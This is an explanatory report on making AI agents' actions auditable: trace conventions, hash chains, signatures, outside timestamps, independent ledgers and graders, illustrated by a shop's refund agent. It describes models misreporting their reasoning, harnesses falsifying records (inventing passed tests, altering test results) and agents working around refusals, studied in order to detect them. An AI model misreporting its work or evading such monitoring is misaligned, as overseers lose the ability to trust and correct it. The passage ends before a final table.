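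Nobody can reliably fill such gaps afterwards. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes, so that an auditor can tell which agent wrote what even without logs. When all agent identifiers were removed, it identified the right agent 22–24% of the time, compared with at most 4% for the alternatives. This is a large improvement, but the method does not help when an approval is missing from the record.

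### What OpenTelemetry covers

Most teams start from an existing format for their records. OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI systems set common field names so that one company's software can read another's traces. Each field is required, conditionally required, recommended or opt-in.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* require the record of an agent's run to include the type of operation and the model's provider. The record must also include the agent's name and version, the conversation's identifier and the requested model where these are available. The conventions only recommend recording the model that answered and the token counts. Recording the messages, system instructions and tool definitions is opt-in.

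The rules for tool calls are looser still. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only one field for every tool call, the type of operation. It recommends including the tool's name and makes the arguments and results opt-in. By default, traces contain only details such as model names, token counts and durations, according to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*. With those settings, the record of the coat refund would contain neither the $180 nor the purchase date, and a reviewer couldn't use it to check any of the six rules.

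The conventions in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* include fields for the name of a quality evaluation, its score, a label such as "pass" or "fail", and an explanation. The shop can use these fields to attach a grader's verdict to the run it concerns.

The same list has no fields for approvals, policy decisions or authority, and it has one for a prompt's name but not its version. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader*, an article in a company magazine, argues that the conventions suit a developer looking for bugs. An auditor who wants to know who authorised the agent, or whether a person approved a particular call, needs fields that don't exist yet. The shop can add its own, but software from other companies won't recognise them.

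Sources disagree on whether the conventions are stable. Business Tech Navigator reported that the project had released a stable specification. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reported that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026, and that on 21 August the repository still labelled them "Development" and had no official release. Wang's account is safer to rely on because it gives dates and is more specific, and because OpenTelemetry's earlier pages also use the label "Development".

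The version label matters for records that the shop will keep for years, because the conventions change. One release renamed the field for the model's provider and reorganised how traces store chat history. A reviewer who searches only for the old name will miss every run recorded under the new one. If each trace stores the version of the conventions it follows, the reviewer can tell which name to search for.

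### Calls to other people's servers

Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. One company may run the agent and another the tool. According to Greptime, the agent and the tool's server then produce separate traces, with nothing to link them. If the shop's courier runs the parcel-tracking tool, a reviewer can see that the agent asked about a parcel but can't find the record of how the courier's server handled the request.

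Version 1.39 of OpenTelemetry's conventions added rules for MCP that join the two traces, provided that both sides pass on a shared trace identifier. Greptime lists no further changes to these rules in versions 1.40 and 1.41. The rules close the gap only for servers whose operators adopt them, which the shop can test with one call to each server. Where the traces don't join, the shop should at least record the session and request numbers that MCP messages carry, so that someone can match the logs by hand.

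### Where a harness loses evidence

A harness can log every tool call and still lose the reason for one. Shah and Kathrotia trace such losses to when the harness moves information between four places: the model's current prompt, the session history, memory that lasts between runs, and the outside systems the agent acts on.

Compaction is one of these moments. When a conversation grows too long for the prompt, the harness replaces the older messages with a summary. Suppose a customer mentions early on that she has closed the account she paid from. The summary omits this, and the agent sends the refund to the closed account. The tool calls look normal because the rule is to refund the original payment method. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, summaries kept on average only 17% of the conditions that users had set. The record should therefore list the conditions set before compaction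 and which of them the summary kept, with a pointer to the full conversation.

An agent can treat a customer's claim as fact if its memory doesn't preserve who made the claim. Say a customer writes that the returns manager gave him until June. The harness saves the claim and later merges it with other notes into "returns manager extended the deadline to June". In the next run, the agent treats this as a recorded exception and refunds him. Researchers found this loss of source in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Storing a label with each memory to show its authority prevented the unauthorised actions that followed. For an audit, each memory also needs a link to the message it came from.

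Undoing a step is the third danger. Some harnesses return a failed run to an earlier point, which removes steps from the conversation but doesn't reverse a payment already made. The server that runs the model may also keep cached data from the abandoned steps. In 25 of 63 cases in another study, this cached data changed a decision even though the text was no longer in the request. A reviewer with the exact prompt would still not have everything that influenced the answer. Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to record which cache the model used, or to note that the provider doesn't disclose it.

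They tested their proposal on 240 runs and planted a fault in half of them. The faults included dropped conditions, memories without sources, reused approvals and incomplete rollbacks.

| Record | Faults detected (of 120) | False alarms (in 120 sound runs) | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spans in the style of OpenTelemetry | 28 | 42 | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 20 | 0 | 16.7% |
| Shah and Kathrotia's full record | 118 | 0 | 98.3% |

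Removing the links between each piece of information and its source reduced the share of faults traced to the right step from 98.3% to 48.3%, the largest drop from any omission tested.

The comparison favours the full record because the record's designers also chose the faults, and they planted them in controlled runs rather than a live service. The faults don't include misreading a correct date. A harness could record every transfer in the coat run without triggering any of these checks, so the shop still needs to compare the agent's date with the order system's.

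### The log of changes

A trace can show that the coat run used version 41 of the prompt, but not who wrote that version or why. The shop needs a separate log of changes to the agent itself to record that. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends that organisations version their prompts, search indexes, tool definitions and safety policies, and record approvals, exceptions and the reasons for them next to the technical changes.

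In one of their scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, its reviewers need to know which model and prompt were live in that channel, whether anyone made an emergency fix and who authorised it. In many organisations, the answers are scattered across configuration files, release logs and emails.

For the shop, one entry might read: "14 April. Order tool now returns dates as 04/03/2026 instead of 4 March 2026, to match the new stock system. Requested by the warehouse team, approved by the head of customer service. Tested on 50 past returns." With that entry, a reviewer can search only about a week of runs for misread dates, roughly 10,000, instead of every run since launch. The reviewer can also ask how many of the 50 test returns had ambiguous dates.

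The two logs work only if they share identifiers. Companies often release a new version to some customers first, so the date of a run doesn't show which version handled it. Each trace therefore has to include its own version numbers. If the model's provider switches to a newer model, the shop should log the switch as it would a change by its own staff.

Nian and colleagues note that Ojewale and colleagues' scheme covers a model's life cycle, from training to monitoring, but not an agent's tool calls, retries or delegation. An investigator of the coat refund needs both the trace, which records the refund, and the change log, which helps explain where the fault came from.

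### What the model's written reasoning shows

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. In the coat run, the text might read "bought 3 April, 17 days ago, eligible". This is a good lead on why the refund was issued, since the wrong date fits both the data and the result, but it may not be the actual explanation.

The reasoning text doesn't prove why the agent paid, however. Shah and Kathrotia assume that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, which is one reason they want the harness, not the model, to write the record. The text shows only that the model produced those words before it paid. Even if the agent had read the date correctly, it might have given in to an insistent customer. The customer's insistence may have played a part even if the reasoning never mentions it.

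A reviewer can test the explanation by replaying the run several times with the date as "4 March 2026" and everything else unchanged. If the agent now refuses every time, but still pays in replays with the ambiguous date, the misreading very probably caused the refund. The replay requires the exact prompt, tool results, versions and settings, so a shop that saves only the reasoning can't run this test. The shop should keep the reasoning where the provider supplies it, but should label it as the model's own account.

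### How much to keep, and for how long

Storage is rarely an obstacle for a text-based agent. Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged 524 bytes each, without the full text. At 20 records per run, the shop would produce about 105 megabytes a week. If the messages and tool results took up 100 kilobytes per run, they would add another gigabyte a week. Storage becomes a real expense for very large services. A million runs a day with a thousand records each would fill about half a terabyte a day. Screenshots are also expensive to store, because an agent that works through a screen can generate gigabytes of them in a single long run.

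Recording doesn't slow the agent much either. Shah and Kathrotia's basic records each took a median of less than 0.1 milliseconds. Nian and colleagues describe a tool that also checks each call against policy before it goes ahead. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond.

Privacy is the harder problem, because a complete record will include customers' addresses and the family quarrels and illnesses they mention when explaining their returns. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full records can conflict with data-protection law such as the EU's GDPR, which requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need. They list possible remedies, including redaction and recording only what the policies require, but don't establish which leave a record good enough for an audit.

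Recording only what the six rules require would protect customers well. But the audit trail might then have stored the purchase date in a standard format and discarded the original "04/03/2026", because nobody had foreseen that the format would matter. A compromise is to keep the facts the rules need for a long time and the full text for a shorter time, with stricter limits on access.

For services with sensitive data or large volumes, OpenTelemetry similarly recommends putting the content in a separate store with its own access controls and keeping only a reference to it in the trace. Engineers can then look into a slow run without reading a customer's messages. Monitoring systems often keep only a sample of traces to save money, but OpenTelemetry advises uploading the content whether or not the trace is in the sample, which also helps auditors. The shop should check that its software does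 this, since the disputed refund may well fall outside the sample.

For identifiers, Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, which are codes computed from the original value with a secret key. The same customer number always produces the same code, so a reviewer can link a customer's runs without seeing the number. Hashing would not work for the purchase date or the amount, because the auditor has to read those.

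The law sets some retention periods, but the shop has to choose its own within them. It should keep the full text for at least as long as a customer can dispute a refund. Shah and Kathrotia add an exception for original messages that feed the agent's lasting memory, which the shop has to keep for as long as it keeps the memory. If the agent still uses the note about the June deadline next year, someone may need to find out that it began as a customer's claim.

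## Making the record checkable by an outsider

The shop writes, stores and can edit its own audit trail, so even if the trail contains every field a reviewer needs, an outsider also needs a way to detect edits. Suppose the finance department asks about the coat refund, and an employee who doesn't want to explain it changes the purchase date in the database from 04/03/2026 to 03/04/2026 before answering. The shop writes the day first, so the coat now appears to have been bought on 3 April and the refund looks correct.

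### A hash chain on three entries

The usual protection is a seal, a code that shows whether a record has changed since the harness wrote it. Seals rely on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, any change gives a different one, and finding another text with the same hash is impractical.

In a hash chain, each hash also depends on the one before it. The table shows a chain for the coat refund, with short invented hashes instead of real 64-character ones.

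| Entry | Content | Input to the hash function | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order lookup returned purchase date 04/03/2026 | Fixed starting value + entry 1 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent counted 17 days and applied the 30-day rule | 7c1e + entry 2 | b904 |
| 3 | Refund tool paid $180 | b904 + entry 3 | 25fa |

*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives the formula hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ), where eᵢ is entry number i, hᵢ is its hash, ‖ joins two texts, and SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. The harness has to write all entries in one fixed format, because even a stray space would change the hash.

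To check the chain, an auditor recomputes every hash and compares it with the stored one. If the employee swaps the digits in entry 1, its hash comes out as, say, 41d8 and doesn't match the stored 7c1e. If the employee overwrites 7c1e with 41d8, entry 2 fails the check, because its hash was computed using 7c1e. The employee therefore has to recompute all three hashes. The altered chain then passes every check, but it ends in a different hash, say 9b36 instead of 25fa. The auditor will notice only if someone beyond the employee's reach has kept a copy of 25fa, but that one copy is enough to reveal a change to any of the three entries.

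Removing entries from the end takes even less work. Entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain on their own, so a record that has lost the payment still passes. Entries can also be lost by accident. Shaw studied a service that approves or refuses each of an agent's tool calls and adds its decisions to a hash chain. With the database set to confirm entries before they were safely on disk, crashes in five runs erased the entries for seven decisions that the service had already sent out, but every chain still verified.

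### Signatures and outside timestamps

A digital signature stops people without the private key from rebuilding the chain. The harness signs the hash 25fa with that key, and anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the private key's holder signed exactly that hash. The employee can recompute the hashes but can't sign the new one. The shop has the private key, though, so it can rewrite the record and sign it again.

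An outside timestamp closes that gap for past entries. The shop sends 25fa to a timestamping authority, which adds the date and time and signs the result, usually under the RFC 3161 standard. The authority never sees the customer's data. If it stamped 25fa on 20 April, the shop can't later present the chain ending in 9b36 as the record from that day. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes this as a proof of existence and integrity. According to *Mandato* (2026), EU law presumes that a record is intact if a qualified provider stamped it.

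The shop can cover a whole batch of entries with one stamp. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash is left, and has that hash stamped. This structure is a Merkle tree. To prove that one entry belongs to a batch of 100, the shop needs to show about seven hashes and none of the other 99 entries, which helps with privacy.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner built such a system in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026). It added a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and it detected every edit, deletion, reordering and conflicting version that they planted. Instead of using a timestamping authority, they published the final hash of each 100-event batch on a public blockchain, for $2.30 per 100,000 events. Whoever controls the system can still rewrite entries added since the last published hash, so publishing more often leaves fewer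 entries exposed.

Nian and colleagues grade these protections from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change the record unnoticed. At level 1 the storage prevents deletion and reordering, at level 2 a hash chain links the entries, and at level 3 the entries are also signed. They warn that sealing a record late doesn't prove its earlier history is intact. If the shop starts signing in June, the signatures can't show whether someone edited the coat's entries in May.

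| Protection | What it proves | What the shop could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | The entries match the last hash | Recompute the chain or cut off its end, if no outsider has a copy of the last hash |
| Signature | The holder of the key signed these entries | Rewrite the entries and sign again |
| Outside timestamp | The entries existed in this form at that time | Change entries before the stamp |
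| All of them together | Nobody has changed the stamped entries since | Leave an entry out, or write a false one, in the first place |

### Why a sealed record can still be false

Entry 2 contains the agent's mistaken count of 17 days, and the seals preserve that mistake. An auditor can still discover it, because entry 1 records the date the order system returned. If the harness had written a false date in entry 1, or skipped the entry, the seals would still have verified.

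Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that seals can't solve this problem. Suppose the claim is that every refund over $200 had prior approval, and the harness's log for the week shows two such refunds, both approved. Those may have been the only two, or the agent may have paid a third without approval that the harness left out. The log would be identical in both cases, including its hashes, signatures and timestamps, so any rule that reads only the log must give the same verdict. Because the claim is true in the first case and false in the second, the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

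Refuting the claim that every refund over $200 was approved takes less evidence than supporting it. One authentic refund over $200 refutes it if a complete list of approvals contains none for that refund. To support the claim, the auditor needs a source that would have revealed any unapproved refund, and the shop's own log can't be that source.

Designers of sealed logs differ in how clearly they admit that sealing can't show whether every event was recorded. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that they aim only for the integrity of events that reach the recorder, not for completeness. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator, but this can only mean that no entry has disappeared since the last checkpoint.

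### How harnesses behave in practice

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used real harnesses to test how much this matters. The title comes from the courtroom rule that a party's account of its own conduct isn't proof of that conduct.

An audit of the source code of sixteen open-source agent frameworks, most of them for coding, found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework wrote the log itself and, in one case, also computed its checksum. The other thirteen kept no such log. A language model made these judgements and had to quote the relevant lines of code. A model from another company also found no checkable record in any framework. People re-judged other properties of the frameworks but not this one. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code, which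 may do better.

Next, they added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding harness, and made aider falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a statement the model never made, that all the tests had passed. All 28 records still passed the hash chain check, as the theory predicts, because the harness computed each hash from whatever it had just written.

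Records can also be incomplete when nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, another widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends several at once, or includes an argument that the harness doesn't recognise, the harness rejects the reply, asks for a new one, and saves neither the rejected reply nor the rejection. With GPT-5.5 running in the unmodified harness, the records of 19 of 28 runs were missing tool calls. In total, 37 of the model's 412 calls were missing.

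The record doesn't show what the agent tried to do in the refused calls, and a reviewer needs that evidence when an agent works around a refusal. No completed action is missing, because SWE-agent never carried out those calls.

Across all harnesses, Dai and colleagues counted 33 misleading records among 365 unaltered ones, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. Of the 28 records SWE-agent produced with each model, 4 were misleading with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 with DeepSeek V4 and 15 with GPT-5.5. Switching models can therefore make an audit trail less complete even if the harness stays the same.

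### Whether a careful reader can tell

The same study tested whether readers can make up for the missing protection. Five harnesses attempted fourteen software repairs, twice each. Three models and a panel of people then tried to identify the software faults from the records. In a separate test, the readers judged 115 records and an altered copy of each. The alteration removed, changed or invented one item, such as a message or a tool result.

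| Reader | Named the fault | Altered copies called altered (of 115) | Clean originals called altered (of 115) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 56 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% of runs | 98 | 48 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 56 | 23 |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 runs | 42 | 11 |

The records were clearly useful, since no model identified the fault in more than 17% of runs from the final code alone. But the models were poor at telling altered records from clean ones. Claude noticed about half of the alterations and raised few false alarms. Gemini noticed 98 but also called 48 clean records altered. Even Claude's error rate would be too high for routine use. If someone altered 100 of the shop's 10,000 weekly records, Claude would catch about 49 of them and also flag more than 500 clean ones.

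Dai and colleagues kept improving their method of alteration until another Claude session, shown both copies side by side, could pick out the altered one only 57.5% of the time. Readers would probably detect cruder alterations more often.

Missing messages were the hardest to notice. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. It rejected all 14 records with the invented test result. But when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases. Newer models may be better at spotting inconsistencies, but no reader can detect an omission that leaves the rest of the record consistent.

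The models also overrated their evidence. They had to quote passages in support of their answers and say whether each passage rested on anything besides the agent's own words. Claude said so for 87% of its quotations and was right for 69%. For Gemini the figures were 96% and 41%, and for DeepSeek 94% and 48%. This standard is generous, because it accepts tool results that the harness itself had filed. Only 16–22% of the quotations came from material that the harness hadn't written. A model used to grade runs is likely to overrate the record as evidence.

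### Adding a second writer

Dai and colleagues propose a process outside the harness that keeps its own record of the run. Every harness has to exchange messages with the model and act on the surrounding system, so the process watches both. A proxy logs every request to the model and every reply, and a separate monitor logs every process that starts and every file that changes. These entries form a ledger that the harness can't write to, with its own hash chain and outside timestamps.

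A short program then compares the ledger with the harness's record item by item. Items found only in the ledger were omitted from the record, and items found only in the record were invented or rewritten.

For the shop's refunds, the payment provider already keeps a suitable ledger. Suppose the provider lists a $60 refund for order 5512, but the harness's record has a $60 refund for order 5519 instead. Comparing totals would not reveal the error, because the number of refunds and the total amount agree. Checking each refund on the provider's list against the record shows that the refund for 5512 is missing from the record, and checking the record against the list shows that the refund for 5519 never happened.

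The shop should give the agent its own account with the payment provider. In one of Zhao's examples, a company's mail server shows four emails sent from an account, but the agent's signed log contains only three. The auditor can't tell whether the agent sent the fourth, because a person may have used the same account.

In the strictest test, Dai and colleagues fixed all their rules before collecting any records. They then ran three harnesses with GPT-5.5 and altered copies of 66 of the 84 resulting records. Comparing the records with the ledgers exposed 64 of the 66 alterations: 19 of 19 inventions, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. The reverse check, which looks for inventions and rewrites, flagged none of the 84 clean records. The check for omissions flagged 15 of them, all from SWE-agent, and did so correctly, because those records lacked tool calls. When the researchers paired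 clean records with the ledgers of other runs, the reverse check flagged every one, so the absence of false alarms wasn't due to lax rules. In a later test of two more harnesses under the same rules, the comparison found 52 of 56 alterations, and the reverse check raised no false alarms.

In an earlier test, the rules needed adjusting because harnesses add some text of their own, such as error messages, which the program has to ignore. With only the exceptions that the researchers had listed in advance, the reverse check flagged 37 of 115 clean records. After they read those records and added more exceptions, it flagged one. The shop should expect to make similar adjustments. In a further test, a model with access to the rules tried to get false entries past them. This exposed a weakness, which the researchers then fixed.

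The monitor watches two points because a harness could falsify what it shows the model as well as what it records. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the model saw the result. The log of model traffic then contained the same false result as the record. The monitor had also logged the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred. Similarly, if the shop's harness changed a purchase date before showing it to the model, a model proxy would log the false date. The auditor would need the order system's own log to detect the change.

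The ledger can be compared with the record mechanically, so no person or model has to read it. Dai and colleagues' improvement came from this comparison. Their model readers named the fault no more often when given the ledger along with the record.

The ledger must hold at least 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks. The researchers' ledger took up 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrote their entire file at every step and the second writer kept each version. For the shop's 1.1 gigabytes of records a week, the ledger would need between 1.2 and 3.1 gigabytes. The proxy added about a millisecond to each call to the model.

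The monitor recorded exit codes but not what each program printed. One of the two alterations it missed was in a run's last tool result, which never went back to the model and so never passed through the proxy. The tests covered only coding tasks of up to seven minutes, all run by one operator. A returns agent would need different comparison rules.

The most serious limit is that a shop running both the harness and the second writer controls the ledger and can rewrite both accounts to match. The model's provider may have its own copies of the model calls, which the shop can't change. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from their strictest test, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. Such copies also can't show what a tool did in the outside world. If no outsider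 holds a copy, the second writer doesn't protect an auditor against a dishonest shop, although it still protects the shop against a faulty harness.

Matching records don't make a decision right, either. A second writer would have confirmed that the order system returned 04/03/2026 and that the agent counted 17 days, but someone would still have to notice that the date and the count are inconsistent.

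### When entries are lost or missing

A crash can delete entries from a record even when no one has tampered with it. The simplest remedy is to save each entry before the agent acts. Shaw's service normally stores each decision safely on disk before it answers, and sends no decision if it can't. In 70 runs with deliberate crashes, network failures and full disks, it handled 155,946 requests, and no decision that reached a client was missing from the chain.

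An entry marked "allowed" doesn't prove that the agent went ahead, because the service recorded 287 decisions that never reached the client and 4,548 that arrived too late. The shop still has to confirm each payment with the payment provider.

When the service can't answer, the agent can either stop or go ahead and leave a note that it acted without a decision. Stopping makes sense for refunds, since a customer can wait a few minutes for money. For an order lookup, a note may be enough. The service's default is to let the agent go ahead, so an operator who wants it to stop has to change that setting.

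Speed isn't a serious obstacle. On a single laptop, Shaw's service handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer organisation. Even with 20 tool calls per run, the shop would need only about one decision every three seconds on average. The tool that Nian and colleagues tested had a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which included checking policy as well as signing and hash-chaining the records. One call in a hundred took longer than 23.1 milliseconds.

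If a log is lost, an investigator can recover only what left a trace elsewhere, such as payments in the provider's list and messages in the customer's inbox. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian and colleagues, 2026) describes a hidden statistical signal that can help to identify which agent wrote which part of a jointly written text. The signal depends on a secret key for each agent, so someone has to build it in beforehand and give the auditor a register of the keys.

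With four to six agents, the method assigned 82–87% of the text to the right agent, far better than it did in the harder test without agent identifiers. It can't check a rule or show that a surviving record is genuine.

### Which protection suits which stakes

Nian and colleagues' scale gives the highest grade to a signed record, even if the harness wrote and signed it alone. On Dai and colleagues' ranking, a log that the harness alone writes and seals reaches at most the second of five steps. The higher steps require a second writer, then an outside timestamp, then a ledger shared by several parties. Dai and colleagues' ranking is the better guide when the auditor has reason to doubt the operator, because it depends on who wrote the evidence. Nian and colleagues' scale is still useful when the main worry is that someone will edit the record later.

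Bindschaedler and colleagues match the choice of outside witness to the kind of dispute, and the table adds the second writer to their advice.

| Situation | Reasonable protection | What the reader still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Staff look for faults in their own agent | Hash chain, on storage that doesn't allow rewriting | The harness and the shop |
| The agent pays out money, and finance checks the payments | The same, plus a daily comparison with the payment provider's list | Steps the provider can't see, such as the identity check |
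| The shop and a regular partner, such as a courier, may disagree | The same, plus signatures and stamps from an authority both have accepted | That the stamped entries were true |
| An error could do serious harm, or the parties have no authority they both trust | A second writer that an outside party runs, hashes on a public blockchain, and no action without a saved entry | Whatever happened beyond the second writer's view |

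For refunds of up to $200, the daily comparison is probably more useful than signatures. It needs only a list that the payment provider already keeps, and it can reveal a payment that the harness never recorded. But it won't reveal that the agent disclosed one customer's data to another, which the shop's specification treats as far more serious. Zhao recommends naming a second writer for each type of consequential action. The mail server is the natural choice for disclosures by email, because it has its own copy of what the agent sent and to whom.

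## Grading runs with rules, models and people

Even with a complete and well-protected record of the coat refund, the shop still has to compare the run with its specification to judge whether the agent handled it correctly. It can do this with fixed rules in ordinary code, a model grader or human reviewers. A model grader works from a rubric, a written list of what to judge and what counts as a pass.

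Two figures describe how well a grader works. Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of defective runs that the grader flags. Specificity is the share of sound runs that it leaves unflagged. A grader that flags every run has perfect sensitivity and zero specificity, so neither figure means much without the other.

### The coat refund under three graders

The coat run passes five of the shop's six machine-checkable rules if the agent verified the customer's identity first. It fails the 30-day rule only if the code takes the purchase date from the order record, rather than from the agent's account, and reads the date with the day before the month.

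A model grader's verdict on the coat refund depends on the material and instructions the shop gives it. If it gets only the customer's request and the agent's reply, it has no evidence of a mistake, because the reply just politely confirms the refund. If it gets the whole trace but the rubric covers only whether the agent handled the request well, it may misread the date too. It is much more likely to catch the mistake if the rubric states that the shop writes the day first and requires the grader to give the number of days between purchase and request.

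A human reviewer can also misread 04/03/2026, especially one used to writing the month first. People are most useful for judging cases the specification doesn't settle and for checking the other graders.

| Grader | What it can decide | Where it fails | When it catches the coat refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in code | Amounts, dates, final state, order of steps | Anything nobody wrote a rule for; the meaning of free text | If the code reads the order system's date correctly |
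| Model grader | Whether a reply is truthful, clear and consistent with the trace | Evidence it doesn't see; questions the rubric doesn't ask | If it sees the order record and the rubric asks about the date |
| Human reviewer | Disputed damage, exceptions, new kinds of defect | Volume, fatigue, differences between reviewers | If the reviewer knows the date format and checks the count |

### Rules about the order of steps

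*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes a language for rules about the order of an agent's steps. It builds on temporal logic, a branch of logic for statements about the order of events. One example is G(search → F cite), where G means "at every point in the run" and F means "at some later point", so every search must eventually be followed by a citation. The shop's equivalent would be that a successful identity check for the same customer must come before every refund. Code can check this from the trace, and it gives the same answer every time.

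The harness can enforce some of these rules before any harm occurs. When the agent proposes a refund, the trace shows whether it has checked the customer's identity, so the harness can block the call if it hasn't. If the rule is that every refund must lead to a confirmation message, code can only score it after the run ends, because the agent might still send the message until then.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve artificial workflows that required two to fifty tool calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right final answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of calls. Qwen3-Next-80B passed 69% of the order checks but gave the right answer in only 43% of runs. A check on the final state therefore can't replace a check on the steps, or vice versa.

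They also compared two ways of enforcing the rules. When the harness blocked a forbidden call with a warning but let it through if the agent repeated it, compliance rose for five of the seven models. When the harness ended the run after three violations of the same rule, four models did worse than with the other settings. The shop shouldn't use the lenient version for payments, since an agent could get an improper refund through by asking twice. Instead, the shop could keep blocking the refund but let the agent continue the run.

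The language also produces an overall score, which is 1 minus the broken rules' share of the total weight. With six equally weighted rules, an agent that skipped only the identity check would still score 0.83, so this score, like any average, can hide a serious violation.

Hand-written rules can be too strict. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated refund desk with eight rules and later added one that required the ideal sequence of steps. The new rule caught every planted fault of a kind that the others had missed. But it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the other eight rules had passed, usually because the agent had escalated more than once. A rule about what must come before a payment is less likely to cause such false alarms than one that prescribes the whole sequence.

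### A gate that caught almost nothing

A gate is an automatic check that can block a release or raise an alarm. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, compared what a gate caught with what people found in the same conversations. The agent took food and drink orders in English and Mandarin for a Singapore coffee brand. It filled a cart over several messages and was supposed to place the order only after the customer explicitly confirmed it.

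A program generated test conversations with five to nine customer messages each. A model then graded each conversation pass or fail on three points: whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its replies. The model could also add a free-text note about a suspected bug.

An analyst established the ground truth by reading the full conversations and tool calls and recording only behaviour that recurred across conversations, so one-off mistakes didn't count against the grader.

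In the first batch, the analyst found nine such patterns, and the automatic checks had captured two of them, or 22%. With so few patterns, the 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 55%. Zhang and colleagues then extended the batch to 100 conversations, in which human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. The gate failed none of the conversations, so it caught none of these defects.

The grader's notes did mention a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220 conversations. According to a keyword search, 114 of these notes described a problem with the cart or the confirmation step, such as an order that the agent failed to place after the customer had confirmed it. The rubric had no category for such problems, and the grader filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice.

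Even a failing score for brand voice didn't affect whether a conversation passed the gate, because nobody had connected the scores to it. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a hard-coded check. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, it failed 121, all because the agent returned no response. The grader also wrote quality notes on 144 conversations in which the agent responded, and the gate passed all of them.

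Half of the 30 patterns that people confirmed fell into areas the rubric didn't cover: keeping track of the cart, respecting confirmations and budgets, recovering from problems, and safety. In one test scenario, the customer mentions a dairy allergy after filling the cart, then asks the agent to confirm the order anyway. The grader could record a mistake there only as a problem of intent, voice or personalisation.

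Zhang and colleagues also argue that graders miss defects that they can recognise only by comparing several messages. A grader can spot an invented statistic in a single reply, for example, but has to compare the cart with the earlier conversation to notice an item the customer never ordered. This explanation is plausible, but it does not fit well with the 114 notes, most of which concern such defects. In this case the rubric and the missing connection probably did more harm than the grader's reading.

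Connecting the notes directly to the gate would probably have caused a different problem, false alarms. In a blind check of 80 test conversations, two people together flagged 16 (20%), whereas the grader wrote notes on 57% of the 220. Unless the people missed a great many defects, a large share of the grader's notes were wrong. The study can't confirm this because nobody measured the grader's specificity.

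The exact percentages apply to one agent, one brand and one grader. The test program deliberately used many difficult scenarios, such as cancellations and complicated dietary needs, and the count of 23 defects comes from one analyst's reading. Zhang and colleagues expect the gate to catch a larger share of defects in ordinary traffic, where simple defects are more common. That seems doubtful for this gate, which did not use the quality scores. Other businesses could easily repeat this fault, because one that buys a grader with a standard rubric and displays its scores on a dashboard may still have no alarm that depends on them.

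### When a grader gets credit for faults it can't see

A team can test a grader by planting faults in sound runs and counting how many it flags. Mohammadi's refund-desk study shows how this test can mislead. A scripted agent handled six kinds of request, including returns after the deadline, and always acted correctly. A program then copied these runs, put one fault in each copy and replayed the tool calls so the recorded results matched the altered steps. The graders judged 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six types of fault, along with 100 clean ones.

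Four of the faults did not change the agent's reply. For example, the agent might skip the eligibility check and still send the same confirmation. A grader that read only the request and the reply had no way of detecting these faults, but it still flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs that contained them, which made it look moderately good at catching them.

The grader tended to flag refunds in general, so it looked especially sensitive to faults that can occur only where the agent pays a refund. It flagged the clean originals just as often. Among clean runs, it flagged 13 of the 17 that ended in a full refund, but none of the 50 that ended in an escalation because the deadline had passed, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else.

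Paired discrimination corrects for this by subtracting the share of clean originals that the grader flags from the share of faulty copies that it flags. Suppose the shop copies 50 sound runs and plants a fault in each copy. If the grader flags 30 copies and 30 originals, its sensitivity is 60% but its paired discrimination is 0.60 − 0.60 = 0. If it flags 45 copies and 5 originals, its paired discrimination is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80.

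The table compares Mohammadi's eight rules with two versions of the same model grader. The figures in brackets are paired discrimination.

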